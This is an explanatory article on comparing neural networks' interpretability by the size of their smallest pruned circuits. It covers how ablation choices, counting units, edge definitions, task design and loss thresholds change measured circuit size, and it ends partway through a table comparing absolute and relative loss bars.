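# Comparing the interpretability of neural networks by the size of their smallest pruned circuits

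## What circuit size measures and why models are compared by it

Circuit size measures how much of a neural network is needed to perform one particular behaviour. Researchers pick the behaviour, delete as many of the network's parts as they can before performance drops below a set standard, and count what remains. The measure belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a model's behaviour by its internal computations, and its users take a low count as a sign that a model is easier to understand. In its best-known use, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that language models with almost all of their weights at zero had circuits roughly 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models that predicted their training data about equally well.

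### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token, it keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, and each number in the list is a channel. The stream passes through a series of layers, each with two kinds of component. Attention heads move information from one token's position to another's. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, transforms the information at a single position using units called neurons. The weights, which are numbers learned in training, set how strongly each component reads from and writes to each channel. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a probability for every possible next token.

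Heads and MLPs add their outputs to the stream and do not overwrite it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the stream after layer ℓ as a running sum:

h(ℓ) = h(0) + Σ [ Attn(k) + MLP(k) ], for k = 1, …, ℓ

Here h(0) is the initial encoding of the tokens, and Attn(k) and MLP(k) are the contributions of layer k's attention heads and MLP. The formula leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step. Deletion is a sensible operation because these contributions are added together. If one head's term is removed, the rest of the computation still runs, although later components then work from an altered stream and may give different outputs.

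Ordinary transformers are dense, which means nearly all their weights are nonzero. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) reports that each neuron in a dense network connects to thousands of others and that most neurons seem to perform many distinct functions. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so each concept is spread over many neurons and each neuron carries parts of many concepts. Barez and colleagues stress that this is still a hypothesis for large language models, since neurons that respond to several unrelated things can also arise when there are enough neurons for every concept. Whatever the cause, the computation behind one simple behavior in a dense model is usually spread over many parts that also do other things.

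### Circuits and ablation

A circuit is a subset of a network's parts that still performs a chosen behaviour when the other parts are ablated. Ablating a part means replacing its activation, the value it computes for the current input, with a value that carries no information about that input.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) made this idea standard for language models with *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, continues sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, and the behaviour is called indirect object identification. They treated the model as a graph, with components as nodes and the interactions between them as edges, and looked for the subgraph responsible for the right answer. They first tried setting the activations of the parts outside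 it to zero, but this gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on a part's average output as a kind of constant. So they instead replaced each part's activation with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. An attention head that normally passes on "Mary" then still passes on something name-like, but no particular name.

Ablation makes it possible to run a circuit as a model. For any subset C of the network's parts, ablating the parts outside C gives a smaller model that can be scored on the task like any other.

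### Minimal circuit size as an optimisation problem

The score in most of the recent comparisons is the task loss, the cross-entropy on the prompts that define the behaviour. It is the average of −ln p over those prompts, measured in nats, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. A model that is always certain and right has a loss of zero, and one that splits its probability evenly between the correct token and one other has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. The target loss, written ε, is the task loss that a circuit must reach to count as preserving the behaviour. Gao and colleagues set it at 0.15 by default, which corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 0.86 on the correct token.

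With G for the full set of parts and |C| for the number of parts in C, minimal circuit size is then

S(ε) = min |C| over all C ⊆ G such that task loss(C) ≤ ε, with every part outside C ablated.

Nobody can directly compute the size of the smallest circuit that meets the target for a real model, because a network with N removable parts has 2^N subsets and N is large. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) examines a vision transformer with 74,160 nodes. Researchers therefore use search procedures that find a small circuit that meets the target, without proving that it is the smallest. The published figure, the measured circuit size, is an upper bound on the minimum.

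A toy network in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) shows how loose the bound can be. The network takes two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and combines the outputs of six nodes by exclusive-or (XOR), which gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. Node 1 passes on x₂, nodes 2 and 3 both pass on x₁, nodes 4 and 5 both compute x₁ XOR x₂, and node 6 always gives 0. The duplicates cancel, so the network outputs x₂.

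Suppose a search has reduced this to nodes 1, 2 and 3. Together they give the right output, and removing any one of them breaks it, so a procedure that tries one removal at a time stops there and reports a size of 3. Yet nodes 2 and 3 can be removed together without harm, because node 1 alone is a perfect circuit of size 1. Another search might stop at nodes 2 and 4, which reproduce x₂ together but not individually, and report a size of 2. Hadad and colleagues prove that the common greedy approach, even when repeated until no single node can be removed, does not guarantee a circuit from which no group of nodes can be removed.

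Real searches also return circuits that are larger than necessary. Gao and colleagues note that their pruning algorithm leaves some nodes with negligible effect on the task loss, which they removed by hand from the circuits they wanted to interpret. The measured sizes are therefore upper bounds, and the ratio of two upper bounds does not bound the ratio of the smallest sizes. If the search works better on one kind of network than on the other, part of the measured ratio comes from the search. Zhang makes this point about comparisons of pruned and unpruned models, where apparent differences in size reflect the extraction as well as the models.

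Even a perfect search would give a circuit size that depends on how the researcher set up the problem. The choice of behaviour matters, since closing a quotation mark takes a smaller circuit than tracking a variable's type through a program. The choice of unit matters too. Wang and colleagues counted attention heads, each of which contains thousands of weights, while Gao and colleagues counted edges, each of which is one nonzero weight, so a circuit of 26 heads can't be compared directly with a circuit of 9 edges. Zhang's pruned vision transformers had circuits with far fewer weights than those of the dense original but no fewer nodes, so even which model has the smaller circuits can depend on what the researcher counts.

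The result also depends on the choice of ablation. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested their search on two tiny transformers built to run a known algorithm. The search recovered the correct circuit perfectly when they replaced deleted activations with zeros, but did poorly when they used activations from other inputs. Lowering ε makes the target stricter, which can never reduce the minimum size, because every circuit that meets the stricter target also meets the looser one. How fast the minimum grows as ε falls differs from model to model. A claim that a model's circuit has 200 edges is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the behaviour, the units, the ablation, the target and the search.

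### From explaining one model to ranking several

Early researchers looked for circuits to explain how models work, not to rank them. The "Circuits" programme of 2020, which Barez and colleagues describe as part of the field's foundation, studied image models and aimed to show that their features combine into understandable algorithms. Wang and colleagues had the same aim for language. Their circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads and reaches 87% of the full model's performance. They measured performance by the gap between the model's scores for the two names.

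Wang and colleagues could have made their circuit smaller. A version without several of its 26 heads did the task about as well. The omitted heads included eight "backup" heads, which take over the job of copying the name when the heads that normally do it are knocked out. Wang and colleagues kept these in the full circuit because they wanted it to be complete as well as minimal, accounting for everything the model uses. Someone who wants only the smallest circuit at a given performance would leave the backup heads out, and the later literature on circuit size mostly follows this approach.

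Circuit size became a routine output once the search for circuits was automated. Conmy and colleagues broke the usual procedure into three steps: choose a behaviour and a metric, choose the units, then test connections one at a time and remove those that do not matter. They wrote an algorithm for the last step. On the task of completing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17, it kept 68 of the 32,000 edges in their graph of GPT-2 small. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (Cao, Sanh and Rush, 2021) had already used gradient descent to search a language model for subnetworks that carry out linguistic tasks such as labelling parts of speech, and had plotted accuracy against complexity. Gao and colleagues later cited this work as a model for their own pruning.

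Comparisons between models developed gradually. *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) proposed to run automated circuit discovery on ordinary networks and on networks whose training penalises long-distance connections, and to compare them partly by the speed of the search. It hypothesised that modular training might narrow the search, but also that it might distort the network and make good circuits harder to find. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) made size part of the definition of a circuit, which they took to be the minimal subgraph that is faithful to the model's behaviour on a task. In practice, they searched for the smallest subgraph that kept at least 80% of the full model's performance. They studied the Pythia models, a family of language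 models that differ in size but share their training data, and found that larger models tended to need larger circuits. They reported this as a fact about scale. It would have been odd to conclude that the larger models were less interpretable, since the algorithm for indirect object identification looked much the same across sizes.

Gao and colleagues' main quantitative measure of interpretability was the number of edges in the pruned circuit, taken as a geometric mean over a set of simple programming tasks. They used it to judge whether a change in training had worked. OpenAI's summary of the study plots each model's capability against its pruned circuit size and labels the circuit size axis "interpretability".

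### Why a smaller circuit should mean a more interpretable model

The case for that label is that a mechanistic explanation of a model's behaviour must cover what each responsible part does and how the parts combine. A circuit that needs several thousand connections therefore leaves far more to explain than one that needs nine. This difference can affect whether an explanation is feasible at all. Gao and colleagues spent roughly one researcher-day on each of the three circuits they interpreted by hand, even though they had chosen those circuits for their apparent simplicity.

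Superposition is a second reason to compare models by circuit size. Suppose a model stores the fact "this string opened with a single quote" in one channel. A circuit for closing the string then needs that channel and little else. If the model instead spreads the fact over two hundred channels that also carry other facts, the circuit has to keep a large share of them to reach the target loss, and a reader who inspects any one of them sees a mixture. On this view, a larger circuit is a sign of a more entangled model. The ablation also tests whether the mechanism is separable, because a mechanism that depended on the rest of the network would fail once everything outside the circuit was removed.

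Circuit size also has a practical advantage, which probably explains much of its appeal. A program can compute it for dozens of models without asking people whether each circuit makes sense to them. Such human judgements are slow and hard to keep consistent across models. Hadad and colleagues describe the preference for small circuits as a common convention in the literature.

Inferring interpretability from circuit size still requires assumptions. Gao and colleagues argue that interpretable models should be easy to untangle, and that individual behaviours in them should therefore have compact, standalone circuits. A comparison by circuit size relies on the converse, that smaller circuits indicate a more interpretable model. This assumes that the effort of understanding a behaviour grows with the number of parts, that an average part takes about as much effort to understand in one model as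 in the other, and that the intact model really uses the circuit. None of these assumptions follows from the definition of S(ε), which does not refer to readers or explanations, and Gao and colleagues themselves call circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability".

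## Choose the behaviours and the units to count

### Turning a behaviour into a test set

A behaviour such as "closing a string correctly" has no sharp boundary, so researchers replace it with a set of prompts and a correct next token for each. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 such tasks by hand, all in Python, the only language in their models' training data. Each task forces a choice between two continuations. In one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. In another, a program sets a variable to either an empty set or an empty string. When the variable's name appears again, the model has to follow it with `.add` if the variable is a set or `+=` if it is a string.

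The prompts come in pairs with opposite answers, which rules out trivial circuits. In the variable task, the two prompts of a pair differ only in how the program first sets the variable. If a circuit gives one of the two answers the same probability p on both prompts, its average loss on the pair is at least −½[ln p + ln(1 − p)]. This bound is lowest at p = ½, where it equals 0.69 nats. To reach the default target loss of 0.15, a circuit has to carry information about the variable from the place where the prompts differ to the end.

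The main weakness of narrow prompts is that a circuit does not have to do much else to perform well on them. Every prompt in the quotation task ends exactly where a closing quote is due. The circuit that Gao and colleagues found has 12 nodes and 9 edges, which detect the opening quote, classify it and copy its type forward. It does not work out whether the string has finished, although a model that writes code needs to know this. The circuit's two neurons and its attention channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only 9 of them. When Gao and colleagues looked at the same nodes across all of the training data, only some of them still responded to a single concept. The circuit therefore explains how the model chooses the type of closing quote, but not how it handles strings in general.

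The tasks are also easy, because every model in the comparison must be able to do them. A model that fails a task when intact will rarely contain a circuit that passes. Gao and colleagues expect their method to give extremely large and complicated circuits for complex behaviours in more capable models, so a ratio measured on simple tasks may not hold for harder ones.

### Combining sizes across tasks

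Circuit sizes vary widely from task to task, and the choice of average decides which tasks dominate the result. Gao and colleagues use the geometric mean, which for n tasks with circuit sizes s₁, …, sₙ is

(s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ)^(1/n)

For two tasks with circuits of 10 and 1,000 edges, the geometric mean is 100 and the arithmetic mean is 505. The arithmetic mean depends almost entirely on the larger circuit. If the smaller circuit doubled to 20 edges, the arithmetic mean would rise by only 1%, to 510, while the geometric mean would rise by 41%, to 141.

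The choice of mean can change which model appears to have smaller circuits. Suppose a second model needs 20 edges for the first task and 500 for the second. Its geometric mean is also 100, so the two models tie, but its arithmetic mean is 260, about half that of the first model. The geometric mean suits a comparison reported as a ratio, because the ratio of two models' geometric means equals the geometric mean of their task-by-task ratios. A claim of "16 times smaller" then describes a typical task, though not necessarily any particular one.

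The drawback is that the geometric mean treats every halving alike. A reduction from 4 edges to 2 counts as much as one from 1,000 to 500, although the second saves a reader far more work. The average also depends on which tasks are in the suite. Two of the 20 Python tasks are versions of the variable task, one with varying names and one with the same name throughout, and at least six others depend on whether a colon comes next. A model with an unusually small circuit for handling colons would therefore score better on several tasks at once.

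### From attention heads to single weights

The next choice is which unit to count. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied circuits at several granularities, and their figures for Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, differ widely from one granularity to another.

| Unit | Number in Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 234 |
| MLP neurons | 239,616 |
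| Learned features (about 16,000 per layer) | 425,984 |
| Weights | about 2.6 billion |

Attention heads and MLP blocks are the coarsest units in common use, and researchers often call them components. Testing them takes little compute because there are few of them, but each does a lot of computation that the count doesn't measure. Neurons and channels are the next coarsest units.

Learned features come from a second network, a sparse autoencoder, which researchers train to approximate the original model's activations at some layer by combining a few patterns from a large dictionary. Each pattern is a feature, and researchers hope it corresponds to one concept. On Li and Subramani's prompts, the autoencoders failed to account for between 6% and 53% of the variance in the activations, depending on the layer. Li and Subramani added this remainder back and held it fixed while they ablated features.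 A feature circuit tested this way gets help from the remainder, which still carries information about the input but is not counted in the circuit's size.

Gao and colleagues work at the finest level. They define a node as an individual neuron, an attention channel (one number in a head's queries, keys or values, the vectors that determine which positions it reads from and what it copies), a read from one residual-stream channel, or a write to one. An edge is a nonzero weight that connects two nodes. In their smallest possible MLP circuit, a single neuron reads from one channel and writes to one channel. This circuit has 3 nodes (the read, the neuron and the write) and 2 edges (the weight from the read to the neuron and the weight from the neuron to the write). Someone who counted components would record the same circuit as one MLP block.

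Some choices in these definitions are arbitrary. A head's query and key channels mostly work in pairs, so each pair usually adds two nodes to the count. Gao and colleagues write that they should have switched the two on and off together, which would have changed the node counts without changing any model. They also search only over nodes, then count every nonzero weight between the surviving nodes as an edge. In a dense model nearly all of those weights are nonzero, so the counting rule itself raises the model's edge count.

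Another choice is whether a circuit can differ between token positions. Gao and colleagues apply one mask to all prompts and positions, so a neuron that matters only at the opening quote is kept at every position. Other circuits treat the same neuron at each position as a separate node. A position-specific circuit shows where in the prompt each step happens, but it needs prompts with a common layout, and its node count can't be compared with that of a fixed circuit. On a 21-token prompt, a head kept at every position counts as one node in a fixed circuit and 21 in a position-specific one.

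### Three meanings of "edge"

Gao and colleagues count each individual weight as an edge. "Edge" has two other meanings in this literature, and edge counts under the three meanings differ by orders of magnitude.

In most automated circuit discovery, including the work of Conmy and colleagues, an edge is a link through which a later head or MLP block reads what an earlier one wrote to the residual stream. Each edge stands for many weights. In Pythia-160m, which has 768 channels and 12 heads per layer, a head's output passes through 64 × 768 = 49,152 weights before any other component reads it.

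In studies of models with sparse attention, an edge can also be a link between two tokens within a head, where one attends to the other. The number of these edges depends on the prompt. Each token can attend to itself and every earlier token, so one head has 231 possible edges on a 21-token prompt. A reduction measured in these edges can therefore be very different from one measured in heads.

The circuit for closing a quotation shows why counts at different granularities cannot be converted into one another. It has 12 nodes and 9 edges but only two components, one MLP block and one attention head. If a dense model used hundreds of neurons in one MLP block and every channel of one head for the same job, it would also have two components, so counting components would hide the difference that Gao and colleagues set out to measure.

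Dividing by the total number of units does not solve the problem, even when the definition of an edge stays the same, because the fraction and the count can rank two models differently. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted circuits made of links between components (edges) from five Pythia models. Pythia-1b has more parameters than Pythia-410m but fewer layers and heads, so its graph has 10,009 possible edges, compared with 80,581 for Pythia-410m. On a copying task, Pythia-1b's circuits kept 9.1% of its edges, or about 900, while Pythia-410m's kept 4.4%, or about 3,500.

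Researchers also have to ablate the same units that they count. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested sets of edges in two ways. In the strict test, only the selected edges carried normal activations. In the lenient test, which they say most circuit studies use, all of a component's outgoing edges carried normal activations if at least one of its edges was in the set. For the edges shared by all of a model's circuits, the lenient test gave accuracy 22 percentage points higher than the strict test in the smallest model and 85 points higher in the largest. A study that counts only the selected edges but uses the lenient test will report a circuit much smaller than the one it ran.

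### What coarse and fine circuits capture

Granularity also affects what a circuit is a circuit of. Li and Subramani asked whether the same units matter for every example of a task, which they call consistency, and whether those units matter more for that task than for others, which they call specificity. They used six tasks:

- adding two-digit numbers
- evaluating logical expressions
- indirect object identification
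- answering multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects in a passage
- answering science exam questions from an easier set
- answering science exam questions from a harder set

They ran these on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, and on Qwen3 4B. The five models have between 234 and 1,188 components and between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons.

For each of 1,000 examples per task, Li and Subramani used an attribution method, which estimates from gradients how much the model's answer depends on each unit. They took the top-scoring 10% of units as the circuit for that example. The circuit for the task was the set of units that appeared in at least half of the example circuits. They did not look for the smallest circuits, so their results concern which units matter but do not show how few are enough.

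Li and Subramani measured consistency as the share of an example's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit. The median was 88.6% for components and 3.9% for neurons. A second attribution method gave 78.4% and 4.5%. Neurons were still reused far less than components when they varied the size of the example circuits from 1% to 30% of all units.

To measure specificity, Li and Subramani compared the accuracy a task lost when they ablated its own circuit with the average it lost when they ablated the circuits of the other five tasks. The difference, called the specificity gap, was 0.7 percentage points for components and 29.4 for neurons. Ablating another task's component circuit therefore did about as much damage as ablating the task's own. The second method gave gaps of 5.4 points for components and 26.8 for neurons, and the contrast remained when they replaced activations with averages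 instead of zeros.

In the Gemma models, some of the component result follows from the fixed circuit size. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks, and a 10% circuit contains 24 components. The example circuits for addition contained 23.7 MLP blocks and 0.3 heads on average. Any two selections of 24 blocks from 26 share at least 22, so circuits made almost entirely of MLP blocks could hardly differ between tasks. The fixed circuit size can't be the whole explanation, though, because task circuits in the Llama and Qwen models consisted mostly of attention heads, and their specificity gaps were between −0.6 and 2.7 points under the same attribution method. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. Li and Subramani suggest that these blocks serve general functions that any task needs, such as storing knowledge.

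Indirect object identification shows why fine-grained circuits can be unstable. Ablating the task's neuron-level circuit left accuracy unchanged. Li and Subramani found the same with learned features in Gemma 2 2B, where ablating the 256 features shared by at least half the examples left accuracy at 100%. When they ablated each example's own top features, the log-probability of the correct name fell by 12 to 20 nats. They conclude that the shared features encode the sentence template, and that the features that identify the correct name vary between examples.

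Features were otherwise no better than neurons at combining consistency and specificity. Average consistency in Gemma 2 2B was 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons, and specificity was nearly the same. The feature circuits were about ten times smaller, averaging 226 features against 2,242 neurons. Much of this difference comes from selecting the top 10% of units, because only 10,700 to 31,100 features received a score on any one example, while there were 239,616 neurons. Ablating the smaller set still did about as much damage, so changing the unit can shrink a circuit tenfold even when the model and task stay the same.

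The attribution method mattered too, and changing it altered a component circuit more than changing the task did. Li and Subramani measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of units two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. For the same task in the same model, circuits from the two methods had an average overlap of 0.23 for components and 0.16 for neurons. Component circuits for two different tasks, both found by the first method, overlapped by 0.56.

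A low count of heads and MLP blocks is therefore weak evidence of a compact mechanism. The circuit may consist of a few large components that every task uses, with the computation specific to the behaviour hidden inside them. A count of neurons or weights better reflects that computation, but it depends more on the prompts. Gao and colleagues require one mask to work for a whole task. If different prompts rely on different neurons, the mask has to include enough neurons for all of them, so a more varied test set will tend to give a larger circuit. Li and Subramani studied only dense models of up to 4 billion parameters and did not include multi-step tasks. Their figures for neurons may not carry over to weight-sparse models, whose training discourages spreading a concept over many neurons.

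### Varying the inputs while the task stays the same

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested how much a circuit depends on the inputs by changing the words in the prompts while keeping the task the same. The model sees five random words, a target word and ten more random words. The first five words then appear again, and the model has to predict the target. They sorted words into four bands by frequency in the training data, matched the bands for word length, and added a control condition that mixed the bands. They ran the search algorithm of Conmy and colleagues on five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, with three independent sets of prompts per condition, which gave 75 circuits. Each circuit is a set of links between components, and the links apply at all token positions.

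The circuits looked specialised by word frequency. In the four larger models, rarer words gave larger circuits. In Pythia-1.4b, for example, the circuits kept 3.2% of all edges for the rarest band of words and 2.5% for the most common. Circuits from the same band also overlapped more: in that model, two circuits from the same band but different prompts had a Jaccard overlap of 0.385, compared with 0.366 for two from different bands. But this difference in overlap was small compared with the variation between repeated searches.

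The circuits' behaviour gave little sign of specialisation. When Bayat Makou and colleagues added the edges found in only one condition to the edges common to all five, accuracy on the other conditions rose by 81% to 97% as much as accuracy on that condition. Only 1% to 2% of these condition-specific edges appeared in all three searches for their condition. In the four larger models, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy. The researchers conclude that the search picks one of many interchangeable circuits, and that small changes in the input can change which one it picks. They could not rule out specialisation at particular token positions or inside components, because their edges do not distinguish these.

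This null result could also come from a test that is too weak to detect differences. To check, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules, where the first token told the model either to copy from the prompt or to answer from a memorised table. In six models, direct ablation confirmed that copying relied on attention heads and the memorised answers on MLP blocks. In all six, the same procedure found circuits with little overlap, and the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

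This is a problem for anyone who reads a circuit as a list of the parts a model uses, since a second search may return a different list. It matters less when comparing sizes, because interchangeable circuits can be about equally large. The inputs had a modest effect on size. In Pythia-1.4b, the rarest words needed about 28% more edges than the most common, for what appears to be the same mechanism. In a second task, choosing "is" or "are" to agree with a subject, rarer words did not consistently give larger circuits. A similar size difference between two models could therefore come from how common the prompts' words were in each model's training data. The sixteenfold difference that Gao and colleagues found is much harder to explain this way, although they counted single weights rather than edges, and the number of weights may respond differently to a change of words.

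## Choose what replaces a removed part and how much loss to allow

The next two decisions are what to put in place of a deleted part and how much worse the model may perform before the circuit counts as a failure. Both can change the measured circuit size even if the model stays the same.

### What to put in place of the activation

Write a(x) for a part's activation on input x. Five replacements are in common use.

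| Ablation | What replaces a(x) | Information left in |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | None from any input |
| Mean | The average of a over a reference set of inputs | Whatever the inputs in the set have in common |
| Resample | a(x′), where x′ is another input drawn at random from the task | What all the task's inputs have in common, plus the details of x′ |
| Activation patching between paired prompts | a(x′), where x′ is a prompt matched to x | Everything the two prompts share |
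| Optimal | The constant that gives the lowest loss on the task | Nothing about x, but possibly something about the task |

Some researchers use "activation patching" for any replacement taken from another input, and others call the paired version "counterfactual ablation." Strictly, the paired version is only a partial ablation, because the partner prompt was built from x, so its activations can reveal something about x.

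The effect of mean ablation depends on the reference set. The averages that Wang and colleagues used still carried the information that a name should come next. Gao and colleagues average over the whole pretraining distribution, which is not specific to the task, so a circuit has to compute more of the answer.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways a replacement can do damage, deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes information about the current input, and only this kind of damage shows that the part was needed. Spoofing inserts false information, which makes later components treat the input as a different one or gives them contradictory signals.

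*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, by Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), compares two replacements in Pythia-2.8b on the task of naming which of three sports an athlete plays. Replacing every activation with its mean left the model right about a third of the time, no better than guessing. When the replacements came from a prompt about an athlete in another sport, the model was never right, because those activations pointed to the wrong sport.

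Li and Janson designed optimal ablation to keep spoofing to a minimum. With M(x, a) for the model's output when the part is fixed at a, and M(x) for its normal output, the replacement is

a* = the value of a that minimises the average over x of L(M(x, a), M(x))

where L measures how far the two outputs differ. They find a* by gradient descent, starting from the mean. No replacement chosen independently of the input can have a lower expected loss. The loss from a random replacement is an average of the losses from constant ones, and the best constant is at least as good as that average.

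Li and Janson ablated the attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small one at a time on indirect object identification. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resampling, 33% as much as mean ablation and 89% as much as patching between paired prompts. They conclude that spoofing accounts for most of the damage measured with the first three methods.

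The difference also appears in whole circuits. At 1,000 edges (links between components), the best circuits Li and Janson found with optimal ablation were 32% closer to the full model's output than the best they found with paired patching, 62% closer than with mean ablation, and 88% closer than with resampling.

The argument for a single part also works for a set of parts. A circuit that reaches the target loss with zeros, means or resampled values also reaches it with the best constants, as long as the researcher fits those constants to the same loss. So the true minimum size under optimal ablation is never larger than under any of those three methods.

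The drawback is that the constants are trained on the task. They can encode that the next word should be a name, though not which name is right in a given sentence. If a circuit has thousands of fitted constants around it, some of its performance may come from them, but the circuit's size does not include them.

Li and Janson defend optimal ablation by comparing automatically found circuits with ones that researchers had built by hand for two tasks. Under optimal ablation, the best automatically found circuits of the same size improved on the hand-built ones by 29% and 42%. Under the other methods, circuits with fewer edges improved on them by 70% to 85%. This defense depends on the hand-built circuits containing roughly the right parts. If they do, the other methods make them look worse than they are.

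### How the replacement changes the task

Gao and colleagues considered patching between paired prompts but rejected it because it can hide part of a mechanism. In their task about a variable's type, for example, the model has to copy the variable's name to the final token and use it to look up the type. Patching can hide the copying step because the two prompts in a pair use the same name, although the name differs from pair to pair.

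Suppose a search removes the part that copies the name and patches in its value from the partner prompt. The partner prompt supplies the same name, so the output is still correct and the part appears unnecessary. The resulting circuit is smaller, but it leaves out a step that the model needs. Mean ablation instead uses an average over the pretraining data, which does not contain the name, so the circuit has to keep the copying step. In early experiments, Gao and colleagues found it much easier to get good scores with patching, but the circuits were unsatisfying when they inspected them.

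Zero ablation can instead add parts to the circuit. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny transformer built to compute, at each position, the fraction of characters so far that are "x". One of its edges carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the edge has to stay in the circuit. Resampling replaces it with identical information from another input, so the circuit doesn't need the edge.

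This explains why Conmy and colleagues' search, on the same kind of model, did well with zeros and poorly with activations from other inputs (resampling). They judged both searches against the circuit that zero ablation requires. When Miller and colleagues judged the resampling searches against the circuit that resampling requires, all three search methods they tested recovered it perfectly. In other models, zero ablation may not need the larger circuit, since zero and the mean are both constants.

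Proponents of causal scrubbing, a stricter test of circuits, argue that mean ablation can push a model into states it never normally reaches, affect performance unpredictably, and remove variation that the model relies on. Gao and colleagues reply that unusual states matter only if the circuit depends on the deleted nodes, and that such states should hurt performance far more often than help it. On this view, mean ablation may understate a model's interpretability but is unlikely to overstate it. They concede that replacing deleted nodes with arbitrary values from the pretraining distribution would be a stronger test, and that it was much harder for their circuits to pass.

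Their reply is more convincing for a single circuit than for a comparison. If spoofing inflates one model's circuits more than another's, it changes the ratio of their sizes. A dense model seems more vulnerable to this, because each neuron that stays in the circuit reads from nearly every channel, including those frozen at their means. Some of the resulting damage is evidence of the entanglement that the measure is meant to detect, but some may come from the unusual combination of values. Repeating the comparison with optimal ablation would help separate these two effects.

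### One published circuit, many scores

Miller and colleagues showed how much these choices matter by retesting the best-known circuit in the field, the one that Wang and colleagues found for indirect object identification. The score is the share of the full model's logit difference that the circuit recovers. A logit is the raw score that a model gives a token before it converts scores into probabilities, and the logit difference is the score of the right name minus the score of the wrong one:

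100 × [F(right) − F(wrong)] / [M(right) − M(wrong)]

Here F is the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, and M is the full model. Wang and colleagues had reported 87% when they ablated nodes, replaced activations with means, and let the circuit include a head at some token positions but not others. Miller and colleagues varied each of these choices. Some combinations gave scores above 100%, which means the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the full model does. Others gave scores below 0%, which means the circuit favours the wrong name.

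Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the score substantially. Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, but the difference was statistically significant only for nodes. Ablating at every token position also lowered the score. The version closest to what Wang and colleagues had claimed about the model used edges at specific positions, and its median score was well above 100%.

The score also rose with the number of sentences used to compute the means. It was higher when Miller and colleagues calculated a percentage for each prompt and then averaged the percentages than when they averaged the logit differences first. Scores for individual prompts varied widely, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent. The circuit therefore matches the model on average but not on many single prompts.

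These results matter for circuit size because a search adds or removes parts until the score meets a threshold. With a 90% threshold, a search might remove edges from the published circuit under a method that scores it above 100%, but would have to add edges under a method that scores it at 87%. Miller and colleagues conclude that nobody can define the best circuit for a set of prompts without also specifying the ablation and the metric. The seven earlier studies they reviewed all used different methods.

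Later researchers have responded in three ways. Li and Janson argue on principle for one replacement. Bayat Makou and colleagues address the mismatch between nodes and edges by testing exactly the edges the search selected. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a shared standard, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which fixes the models, the tasks and the partner prompt for every test prompt.

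A shared standard makes results comparable, but it does not determine which replacement is right. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that the partner prompt largely defines the task. If the partner prompt is an indirect-object sentence with one name replaced by a random one, the circuit only has to rank the right name above a random name. A circuit that passes the benchmark may therefore lack the kind of steps that Gao and colleagues wanted to keep.

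### How much loss to allow

An absolute bar, such as Gao and colleagues' default of 0.15 nats, requires every circuit to reach the same task loss, whatever the full model's loss is. Since the loss is an average over prompts, a circuit can pass while failing on some of them. For example, a circuit that gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 on nine prompts out of ten can give it a probability of only 0.24 on the tenth and still reach 0.15 nats.

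An absolute bar on loss after pruning leaves some models more room than others. Suppose the bar is 0.15 nats, and before pruning one model has a task loss of 0.14 and another has a loss of 0.02. Pruning can raise the first model's loss by only 0.01 nats, so its circuit may have to keep many parts that each contribute very little. The second model's loss can rise by 0.13 nats, so its circuit can do without such parts. The first model's circuit may then be larger even if its main mechanism is just as compact.

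Comparing models with equal pretraining loss only partly solves this, because two such models can still differ on a narrow task. Gao and colleagues also rescale a pruned model's logits before measuring its loss, which can restore some of the confidence that pruning removed.

Under a relative bar, a circuit must keep a set share of the full model's performance, such as 90% of its logit difference. This allows every model the same proportional loss, but it sets an easy target for a weak model. If there are only two possible answers, a logit difference of d gives the right one a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−d)).

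| | Strong model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|
| Full model's logit difference | 4.0 | 0.2 |
| Full model's probability of the right answer | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Logit difference needed to recover 90% | 3.6 | 0.18 |
| Circuit's probability of the right answer | 0.97 | 0.54 |

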